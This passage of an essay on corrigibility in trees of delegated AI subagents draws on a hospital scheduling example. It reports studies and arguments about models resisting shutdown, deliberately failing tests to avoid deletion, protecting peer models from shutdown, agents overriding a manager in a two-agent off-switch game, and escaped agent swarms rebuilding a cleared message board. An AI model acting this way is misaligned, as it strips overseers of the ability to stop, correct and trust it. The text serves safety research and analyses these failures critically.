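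If this is right, a range of imperfect agents will move towards the same acceptable outcome, and developers would only have to build an agent within that range, not a perfect one. Christiano calls corrigibility a "broad basin of attraction". He compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the sides keep guiding the walker back, rather than along a balance beam, where any slip ends in a fall.

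Whether a small error turns the agent against the director depends on why it accepts correction. It might share her long-term values and accept correction only because that usually serves them. If its values turned out to differ slightly from hers, it would then have a reason to resist her. The agent Christiano has in mind accepts correction because she wants it to, so a mistaken belief about what she wants for outpatients gives it no reason to stop listening to her.

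Christiano admits this is a simplification. Some small changes to a mind would surely destroy its corrigibility, and he sees the designer's task as building agents whose likely errors would not do so.

### An illustration with repair

A toy model shows where Christiano and Williamson disagree. Its numbers are only an illustration. Let eₖ be the error at level k, meaning the distance between what the director wants and what the agents there are trying to do. Each level repairs a share r of the error it inherits, then adds 0.05 of its own:

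eₖ = (1 − r) · eₖ₋₁ + 0.05

The director herself starts with no error.

| Share repaired, r | After 4 levels | After 10 levels | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Never settles |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Without repair, the error grows with the length of the chain. If each level repairs a fraction r of the error it inherits, the total settles at 0.05/r for any r above zero, so the argument is about the size of r. In a tree as shallow as the hospital's, halving the inherited error at each level only lowers the total from 0.20 to 0.09, but in a chain of a hundred levels it lowers it from 5 to 0.10.

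To repair an error, a node has to see it and then be willing to do something about it. If a node sees a share s of the inherited error and corrects a share c of what it sees, then

r = s × c

Corrigibility should bring c close to 1, but it does much less for s. A scheduling subagent that receives the words "shorten the average wait" can't tell from them that the director's sentence had a second half. It would have to compare the order with something else, such as her original message, its knowledge of hospitals or what happens to the patients. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for errors that make an order look odd, like the tenfold dose, than for errors that leave it looking sensible.

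Designers can raise s by requiring fuller briefs. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a research system whose main agent can't watch its subagents and has to judge each report by how well it fits the others. The system allows only one level of delegation. The main agent has to write each brief as if to a new colleague, explaining why the subtask matters, what it has already established, what is still uncertain and which directions it has ruled out. A subagent with such a brief is more likely to notice when its instructions don't serve their purpose.

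### Levels of a tree and rounds of training

Christiano applies the basin argument both to a group of agents at work and to a series of systems, each of which designs the next. The two cases differ in what the agents can check.

While the hospital's tree is running, the director's original message still exists, and any subagent could in principle read it. A misunderstanding at the second level spoils one job and disappears when the job ends. An error that enters during distillation becomes part of the model, so every node in the next tree starts with it, and there is no original text of the model's dispositions to check against. The director takes part in each round and can correct what she notices, but the model's willingness to be corrected may itself drift, in which case c would fall in the toy model.

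Suppose each round repairs half of the error, but only while the error stays below 0.3, because a model with a larger error no longer checks for mistakes. The error has settled at 0.10. If one bad round adds an extra 0.15, the error rises to 0.25 and later rounds bring it back down. If it adds an extra 0.25, the error reaches 0.35 and every later round makes it worse.

This is roughly why Christiano thought developers could focus on a few distinct failures and worry less about slight deviations. It also limits what they can learn from a good record. Fifty rounds at 0.10 would show that repair works near the bottom of the valley, but not how far away its edge is.

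### Objections to the basin

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted that corrigibility would survive an increase in intelligence. He thought an AI that seemed corrigible while it was less capable than people might later reconsider the same principle and draw extreme conclusions from it, so he wanted a version simple enough for people to formalise and check. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasoned, rather than being a principle it consulted and could reinterpret. He gave roughly even odds that somebody could state a clean concept of corrigibility in advance and that it would matter for analysing AI systems.

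Another critic raised a different objection in an online exchange with Rohin Shah. Training reliably improves whatever it measures, so if developers could measure corrigibility perfectly, they could train on that measure and the property would last. Nobody can do this, partly because it would require detecting motives. The basin argument relies instead on the agent monitoring itself, so the agent has to understand corrigibility, want it, and know itself well enough to notice when it is slipping. But learning can weaken the agent's self-monitoring or its desire to be corrigible, or change what it takes "corrigible" to mean. The critic thought the agent was unlikely to catch every kind of drift because so many were possible.

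His example was an AI that studies its supervisor and learns how much she loves her best friend. Because the AI adopts her attitudes, it starts to care about the friend too, and it decides that it would disobey the supervisor if she ever tried to hurt the friend. This one exception will probably never matter, but the AI is no longer corrigible, because it adopted her attitudes, the same habit that made it helpful.

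Shah didn't accept that stability is improbable just because goals could drift in many directions, since a single argument can rule them all out. One could cast doubt on 1 + 1 = 2 in the same way, by pointing to the infinitely many wrong answers. He also thought that goals might drift in any learning system, so this was no special reason for pessimism about corrigibility. The critic agreed that the problem was general, but objected that people were citing corrigibility as the solution to it.

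A third participant said the word "basin" covers two separate claims, that a fully corrigible agent will stay corrigible and that a partly corrigible agent will help its developers make it fully corrigible. He found the second less plausible because a rough version of corrigibility might have flaws that the agent has no reason to fix. Shah answered that the number of possible mistakes matters little when an intelligent agent chooses its own changes. As an example, he said that most ways of handling a glass would break it, but most of the glasses in his house are intact.

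That is a good answer for changes that an agent chooses. But developers are the ones who distill an agent, and a subagent doesn't choose to have its instructions shortened. The agent's good intentions help with those errors only once it or the director can see what has changed.

### Messages that travel furthest

In the toy model, each level adds an error of the same size whatever the message contains. Wentworth objects to large trees because some errors are more likely to be passed up than others. Suppose an agent far down the tree ignores its question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is compelling, the node above passes it on, and so does the next. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and the nodes higher up have to choose between them. Even if every node does its honest best, the messages that reach the top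 will be the most persuasive of an enormous number, whether or not they are true.

The hospital's tree is large enough to show the effect. Suppose each bottom subagent has a 1 per cent chance of producing a false but gripping claim, and each overseer forwards only the most striking of the four reports it receives. An overseer will always choose a gripping claim over ordinary ones unless it checks the claim and rejects it.

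| Share of gripping false claims that each overseer throws out | Chance that a given report to the director is false |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Half | 8% |
| Three quarters | 1% |
| Nine tenths | 0.06% |

When overseers choose one of four reports, they have to throw out about three quarters of these claims to keep them from becoming more common at higher levels. A real overseer would combine reports instead of picking one, which should weaken the effect.

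One suggestion from Wentworth's critics was to let the people in the tree run experiments on a good share of the subquestions, since a false claim is less likely to survive a test, however well it reads. Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic, but he expected people to avoid tests that might refute their own answers and to blame failed predictions on somebody else's subquestion. A corrigible subagent should instead propose the test most likely to prove it wrong, so experiments are a stronger remedy here than Wentworth allowed. The director could try the new timetable in one clinic for a month before using it everywhere, but she could not test a claim about what will happen in ten years this way.

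Another commenter suggested devoting 90 or even 99 per cent of the tree's labour to checking and improving the tree, which has enough labour to make this possible. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do this work too, and that the work seemed about as hard as aligning AI in the first place.

Choosing the right people to imitate might also help. Wentworth thought that copies of himself would watch for persuasive nonsense, but he distrusted that belief. Most people probably think an organisation made up of copies of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and he expected most of them to be wrong.

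### What survives between language models

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measures these losses in a single hand-off between AI agents, from an orchestrator to the subagents that write code for it. Each call starts a new conversation, so a subagent has only what the orchestrator writes and what is in the shared files. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9 per cent), the orchestrator had a detail that the work needed and never passed it on. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out details that arrived after a subagent had written the code. Most cases were in compliance review, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others.

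Longer chains need near-perfect copying, because even if each hand-off kept 99 per cent of an instruction, only about half would remain after 65 hand-offs. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes an agent that was explicitly told to copy its prompt word for word whenever it delegated. After several delegations, two of its instructions had disappeared or badly degraded. In another design, each agent gives the next a reference to the complete history instead of retelling it. In one run of that design, the agent at the end of 65 delegations searched the history and answered correctly. This strongly supports letting every subagent look up the director's own words, although it is only one run, on a task that needed a fact from the record and not a judgement about what somebody had meant.

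An instruction can also lose its force even when its wording is kept. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,296 hand-offs of simulated office tasks. In one task, a company wants to send a summary to a supplier but has not yet obtained security approval. A reviewing agent correctly reports that this blocks the action. A model then writes a hand-off note under some pressure, such as an existing plan. Another agent, which can't see the original policy, reads the note and acts.

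| How the note treated the blocker | Blockers that lost their force | Agents that took the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left it for somebody else to deal with | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

In the supplier case, the note still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality. Sun and colleagues then had agents act twice on each of 64 weakened notes. The agents recognised the blocker 6.2 per cent of the time and took the forbidden action 85.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers restored the full description of the blocker to the same notes, the figures were 99.2 per cent and zero. In the terms of the toy model, the agents corrected nearly every problem they could see, but the weakened notes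 let them see very few.

The rates are not estimates of what happens in ordinary offices, because Sun and colleagues designed the pressures to weaken the blockers, and the acting agents worked under a policy of not stopping for mere caveats. A corrigible agent would have asked about the approval. The several steps of compression also took place inside a single response from one model, so they only simulate a chain.

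Sun and colleagues also tried telling the acting agents to check for authorisation first. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6 per cent, although the notes were as bad as before. One check at the end was catching nearly everything, so a director who looked only at outcomes would wrongly conclude that her tree was passing on her limits.

Prohibitions may be especially easy to lose. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, across 4,416 trials, agents in long conversations kept following instructions to do something but became less likely to follow instructions not to do something. This is drift within one agent, not along a chain, but it suggests rewording prohibitions as positive instructions. The director's limit, "do not delay anyone whose condition gets worse", might last longer as "first book everyone whose condition gets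 worse".

Doubt also disappears between agents, as it did from the hospital's 16 findings. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence laundering". An agent that can barely decide between two searches sends the same query as one that is certain, so the next agent can't tell how sure the first one was. When Shi and colleagues passed on a signal of the first agent's uncertainty, the second became less overconfident in every model they tested. They would like agents to pass on part of their internal state, because a single number can't show why a decision was uncertain. But the director couldn't read that internal state, which is a serious drawback for corrigible subagents. She could act on a sentence of explanation, even though it would carry less information.

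The simulation in Rohit Krishnan's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* is closest to a complete case of goal displacement. Five agents ran parts of a fictional repair company after an outage at a medical customer. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" without mentioning that somebody had decided to hold back an approval. The engineering agent worked from that note and left the hold out altogether, and the operations agent updated the work order from the engineering note. By the sixth round, the company's records omitted the cause and showed a stopped clock on an outage that had lasted long enough for the customer to be owed a credit. A single agent with the same evidence didn't drift.

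Krishnan gives no failure rates, and the agents behaved well in several scenarios he tried before this one. They stayed careful when the test looked like an invitation to lie, and sharing one document kept them accurate. The simulation therefore shows that such a failure can happen, but not that it is likely. The notes also passed between departments rather than up and down a hierarchy.

The most troubling failure came in the fifth round, when all five agents received decisive evidence about the outage but wrote five more reports and corrected nothing. Sun's agents fixed the problem as soon as they could see it, whereas Krishnan's saw it and kept to their job descriptions. Corrigible agents should have told someone, so this result is better evidence about the agents he used than about trees in general. Krishnan speculates that an extra agent could be responsible for keeping the record accurate.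 In the hospital, that agent would need access to the original evidence, because working from the other agents' notes would only produce another summary.

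## Organisations that work to preserve themselves

When a hospital director's tree of subagents has shortened waiting lists as much as she wanted, it has nothing left to do and she can switch it off. A planning office staffed by people would be harder to close, because its manager needs his salary, the ward doctors are used to phoning it, and somebody will probably suggest giving it another job, such as managing the car park.

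An organisation has no wishes, so anyone who claims that it works to preserve itself has to explain what its members, or the people around it, do to keep it going. Sociologists and economists have offered several explanations, some of which rely much more on self-interest than others.

### How survival replaces the mission

Michels traced the change in the German socialists to their need for full-time leaders. A mass party can't settle its business in public meetings, so members leave it to officials, who acquire skills and contacts that the members lack. Many of these officials had been manual workers, and few wanted to give up the salary and respected position the party gave them to go back to the workshop. The government had outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, so leaders who depended on the party for their income had good reason to avoid provoking the government again.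 Michels had belonged to the party and left it disappointed, so he was not a neutral observer.

Selznick's explanation relies less on self-interest. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he described how the Tennessee Valley Authority won over a suspicious region by handing its farm programme to the local agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an association of mostly better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders who could threaten an organisation into its decision-making. The Authority kept its dams and power stations, but its farm staff came to oppose other federal agencies that helped poorer farmers, and the Authority gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership. An official who cared only about the valley might have made the same bargain, because the Authority could not have helped anyone if Congress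 had abolished it.

Sometimes an organisation outlives its mission because it succeeds, and a new mission can then be a good use of it. David Sills's *The Volunteers* (1957) studied the American foundation that raised money against polio through the March of Dimes. The foundation had paid for a vaccine that came into use in 1955. Polio was disappearing, but the foundation still had local chapters across the country, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects. The staff had finished their original work, announced the new purpose and left donors free to stop giving, so this was not goal displacement. It would have been if they had exaggerated what was left of polio to keep their jobs.

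The American government set up its Federal Energy Administration in 1973 to deal with an oil embargo. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) argued that this temporary body had made itself permanent by adopting a larger aim, independence from foreign fuel. A year later, Congress abolished the agency and moved its work to the new Department of Energy.

Downs thought that as a bureau ages, its officials become more willing to change its official aims to keep its machinery running. In 1971 the economist William Niskanen made the idea of self-interest more exact by assuming that officials want the largest budget they can get. Suppose Q extra clinics are worth 100Q − Q² thousand pounds a year to the hospital's director, and each costs £60,000. She would do best with 20 clinics, which are worth £400,000 more than they cost. But a manager who wants a large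 budget, and who alone knows the costs, can offer her 40 clinics or none. Forty are worth £2.4 million and cost £2.4 million, so she has no reason to refuse, even though the second 20 lose the £400,000 gained on the first 20. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy later objected that senior officials gain little from a bigger budget and often prefer a small, interesting office to a large one.

### Whether agencies ever die

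If officials are as good at preserving their agencies as these theories suggest, agencies should hardly ever close. Many political scientists believed that they hardly ever do, and Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) largely confirmed it. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same government.

| | Kaufman | Lewis |
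|---|---|---|
| Agencies studied | 421 that existed in 1923 or in 1973 | 426 created between 1946 and 1997 |
| Closed | 27 | 251 |
| Survival | 85% of the 175 agencies alive in 1923 lasted to 1973 | 41% lasted to the end of 1997 |
| Closures per agency per year | About 0.3% | About 3.8% |

The yearly rates are rough calculations from the totals. At the higher rate, half of a group of agencies would be gone in 18 years, and at the lower rate in about 200. (Lewis's article says that 62 per cent of the agencies closed, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.)

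Most of the difference probably comes from the samples. Kaufman compared two dates, so an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 would not appear in his figures. The 246 agencies he added from 1973 were in his sample only because they had survived until then. He also looked only at agencies in cabinet departments, which may be better protected than independent agencies.

Lewis counted an agency as closed if it lost its name, location and function together, even when its staff and some of its work carried on elsewhere. He did not count it if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger body. In 1995, for instance, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission and gave its remaining duties to a new board. This is the opposite of what one would expect if survival had replaced the mission, because the office closed while some of its work continued.

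Lewis found that agencies were most at risk of closure when their political opponents came to power. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reports that this risk peaks about five years after an agency opens. Closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have seen enough of it. Good performance seems to offer less protection than one would hope. In Britain, executive agencies that missed their targets between 1989 and 2012 were no more likely to close than those that met them, so the surviving agencies aren't necessarily those that served their missions best.

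### Survival without a career

The accounts of Michels, Downs and Niskanen rest on private interests, so they don't transfer to corrigible subagents. A scheduling subagent that exists for one task has no salary to protect and no use for a bigger budget. Sills's foundation needed a permanent staff and volunteers to take up a new mission, but the subagent won't exist once the first mission is complete. Selznick's bargain could reappear only in the tree as a whole, which might keep the support of the hospital's department heads by leaving their favourite clinics out of its plans.

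An agent with no career to protect can still have reasons to keep running. One reason is that almost any unfinished task is easier to finish that way. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A subagent halfway through work on a timetable can work this out without caring about its own existence. But a corrigible subagent works on the timetable only because the director wants it, so it has no reason to continue once she tells it to stop.

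Selection by the people who use AI systems is harder to rule out. Suppose that, because of their designers' habits, half of all new scheduling systems keep records that any other system could take over, and half keep records that only they can read. Each year hospitals replace 30 per cent of the first kind but only 5 per cent of the second, which is more troublesome to replace, and they choose the replacements without regard to record-keeping. After ten years, 80 per cent of the systems in use are the kind that is hard to replace, and the share settles at 86 per cent, even though no system tries to survive. If developers then copy whatever is most widely used, new systems will have the same fault. A corrigible system would tell the director that its records were unreadable to other systems, if it knew that this mattered.

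Training that scores only finished work can reward agents for persistence, just as it rewards them for working around obstacles. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that models can learn to argue for their own survival and carry the habit into new situations. Researchers trained a model on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving, then tested it as a university help-desk assistant during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that the university retain it as the assistant. The researchers taught this habit on purpose, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

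### Selection among groups of agents

Anderson extends the argument to "rogue swarms", groups of agents that have escaped their developers' control. He expects these swarms to be more ambitious than the agents that form them. An agent with a large aim needs more computing power and help than it has, so it is more likely to recruit others. Within a swarm, aims that make an agent seek influence should spread further than modest ones. Any process that removes swarms will also leave the most persistent behind. OpenAI cleared the message board that its agents used in the attack on Hugging Face, without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

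A made-up example shows how strong the last effect could be. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 groups are unusually persistent, and each clearance removes 90 per cent of the ordinary groups but only half of the persistent ones. After three clearances, about 22 groups remain, and more than half of them are persistent. The clearances were still well worth doing, since they removed nearly all the groups, but the survivors would give a misleading idea of what agents are usually like.

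Anderson says that his argument about aims spreading within a group is the more speculative part, and that the Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence for his argument as a whole. The agents in that incident pursued nothing beyond the answers to their test. He suggests that reports of such incidents could enter the training data of later models and strengthen the tendency, though he doesn't expect a large effect. The groups that survive clearances are persistent almost by definition, but his further claim that persistent groups will also be ambitious is a conjecture.

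Selection also needs something that lasts from one round to the next. If the hospital's subagents end with each task and leave nothing behind, there is nothing to select. Shared files, copied systems and further training would each carry something over to the next round.

### Two agents and one off switch

An agent that defers to people when it works alone might stop deferring in company, even if nobody has selected it for persistence. The argument starts from the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. An agent can take an action whose value to a human, u, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or wait and let her decide. If she always decides correctly, waiting is worth at least as much as either alternative:

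E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

If she sometimes makes mistakes, an agent that is sure enough of itself will do better by its own estimate if it ignores her. Agrawal and colleagues show exactly when this happens. Let the agent's belief about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how error-prone she is. The agent waits only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

They then give one manager two agents, each in charge of an advertising campaign. An agent can launch its campaign without her approval, wait for her decision or scrap the campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each cell below gives the first agent's expected payoff and then the second's.

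| | Second launches | Second waits | Second scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is scrapped, each agent prefers waiting to launching (0.49 against 0.48). But when both campaigns are still possible, the first agent does better by launching, whether the second launches (−0.10 against −0.18 for waiting) or waits (0.41 against 0.39). Once the first launches, the second also does better by launching (0.10 against 0.03). Both therefore override the manager, because each fears that if it waits, she will run only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money.

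Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the value of acting together is the sum of the separate values. In that case, any number of agents that would each defer alone will also defer together. In other cases, whether an agent defers depends on how much its action adds when the other has already acted. For the first agent, that amount is 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which has a mean of 0.38 and a variance of 0.32. Sharing a budget has made the agent more certain about a smaller amount, so the limit for waiting falls from 0.5 to 0.16, well below the mean.

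The example starts very close to the limit, at 0.48 against 0.5, so the agents were only just willing to wait. They also choose at the same time, can't talk to each other and never revise their beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues say communication could make the problem better or worse. In an earlier two-agent game, from *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), an agent sometimes preferred more supervision as the human became less reliable.

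A more serious doubt is that the result may not apply to corrigible subagents. The agents in this game defer only when they expect the manager's decision to be worth more than their own, whereas Christiano's corrigible agent waits because its overseer wants it to. We can model that disposition by adding a fixed amount, d, to the payoff from waiting. Either agent gains at most 0.08 by launching instead of waiting, so if d exceeds 0.08, both wait whatever the other does.

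The result could still matter if the disposition is weak. If the money at stake were a hundred times greater and everything else grew in proportion, the gain from launching would be about 8, and a d of 0.1 would no longer prevent it. A safer design would not let the agent trade deference for money. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps obedience separate from an agent's other aims and ranks it above them. So the game is a good reason not to rely on uncertainty to keep a group of agents in check, but it doesn't show that agents with a firm disposition to defer would lose that disposition in a group.

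### Models that resist shutdown

Current models often fail to defer even when they work alone. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept a shutdown, hand over to a replacement or report their own fault. In each scenario, a simulated person raised a problem, the agent learned from its tools how the solution would affect the agent itself, and the person left the decision to the agent. In 26.4 per cent of 6,944 runs, the agent at least protested or hesitated, and it usually did more. This share ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all models, the person never got what they needed in 70 per cent of these cases.

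Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by what an agent does, without assuming that it wants to survive. Among the agents that resisted, 37 per cent mentioned their own fate, 30 per cent the task and 19 per cent other people. These stated reasons may not be the real ones, but results from altered scenarios give them some support. Agents blocked the outcome in 24 per cent of runs when they faced deletion and in 12 per cent when they faced restriction. They failed a knowledge test on purpose in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 per cent when it would not. Concern for others also had a large effect. A coding agent that had to delete itself and its memory resisted in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when the memory held a clinic's only copy of its notes.

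A corrigible subagent might also hesitate over the clinic's notes, and it ought to mention them before deleting anything. The measure doesn't always distinguish this behaviour from resistance. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a resistance rate of 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of those cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but they accept that it can be reasonable. Promising to take the step and never doing it, as 35 per cent of all resisting agents did, is harder to excuse. The scenarios deliberately combine several pressures to resist, so none of these rates describes ordinary use.

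The wording of instructions can change whether a model allows itself to be shut down. In a 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was partway through some maths problems when it was told that asking for the next one would shut it down. It allowed the shutdown in only 7 per cent of runs. This rose to 84 per cent when the user had told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, and to all 1,000 runs when the user had said that shutdown took priority over the problems. It also complied every time if the shutdown came after the work was done.

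The researchers who ran this version of the test concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance, which was therefore poor evidence of a drive to survive. A critic replied that no such drive is necessary. An agent that recognises it can't finish its task if it is turned off is already reasoning in the way people feared, the critic argued, and it can do so again on the next task, where nobody has thought to write the extra sentence. Both may be right about this test. In a tree, every subagent needs to know that a stop order outranks its task, and that instruction, like any other, can get lost as agents pass it down.

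Agents may also protect each other. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) that all eight models they tested sometimes acted against their instructions to save another model from shutdown. The rate reached 99 per cent in some conditions and was higher when the other model had been cooperative. Song told Fortune that the prompts never mentioned protecting anyone (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). According to Fortune, the researchers' explanations included habits learned from human writing, a general dislike of harming other agents and "something resembling AI solidarity".

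A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, makes solidarity the least likely of these explanations. It tested five of the same models and mostly found effects in the same direction, though Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. With four models, the replication also replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose his job after a bad assessment. The models protected him about as much as they had protected the AI. This looks more like misplaced kindness than loyalty to other machines, but an overseer that won't stop a subagent is a problem either way. Such kindness is most likely towards subagents with a long record of good work, which a subagent created for a single task doesn't have.

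These results suggest that several of the models tested are not corrigible.

### Stopping every branch

Even if every subagent is willing to stop, the order still has to reach it. Suppose the director's stop order travels down the tree as her other instructions do, with each node passing it to four more before stopping, and one message in a hundred fails. A failure near the top leaves a whole branch running. On average, about 12 of the 340 subagents would keep working. If she sent the order directly to each subagent, with the same failure rate, the average would be between three and four.

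It would be safer for the director to give every subagent permission to work for, say, ten minutes at a time, so that any subagent that hears nothing stops. This would also help if some subagents are less corrigible than she thinks. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents resisted a step in 30 per cent of runs when they had to take it themselves and in 35 per cent when it happened by default. Of the agents that resisted, 82 per cent prevented the step in the first case and fewer than half did in the second.

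The director also needs a list of what is running, including any agents that her subagents have started. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives the example of an agent in a car factory that can build a second assembly line and put a subagent in charge of it. One version of the agent is indifferent between building a subagent that obeys its stop signal and one that doesn't, while a stricter version avoids building the kind that doesn't. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) calls a goal recursively corrigible if it gives an agent no reason to resist changes or to create agents that would resist them. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour in agents that create others, but also proves that no general method can decide whether an agent that somebody has tampered with will ever become incorrigible. The list has to be complete because the director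 can't rely on inspecting unknown agents.

A helpful overseer can undo a stop order by accident. Many orchestrators restart a subagent that fails to report, which is sensible after a crash. If the director stops the scheduling subagent and its overseer doesn't know, the overseer will see that the timetable is missing and start another copy. So the order has to stop the agent and cancel its task, along with any messages or bookings waiting to go out.

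Stopping everything at once can also do harm. If the scheduling subagent has cancelled 200 old appointments and made only 120 new ones, 80 patients have no appointment, and the agent that was tracking them is no longer running. The director could require the subagent to book each new appointment before it cancels the old one, so that every patient still has an appointment whenever she stops it.
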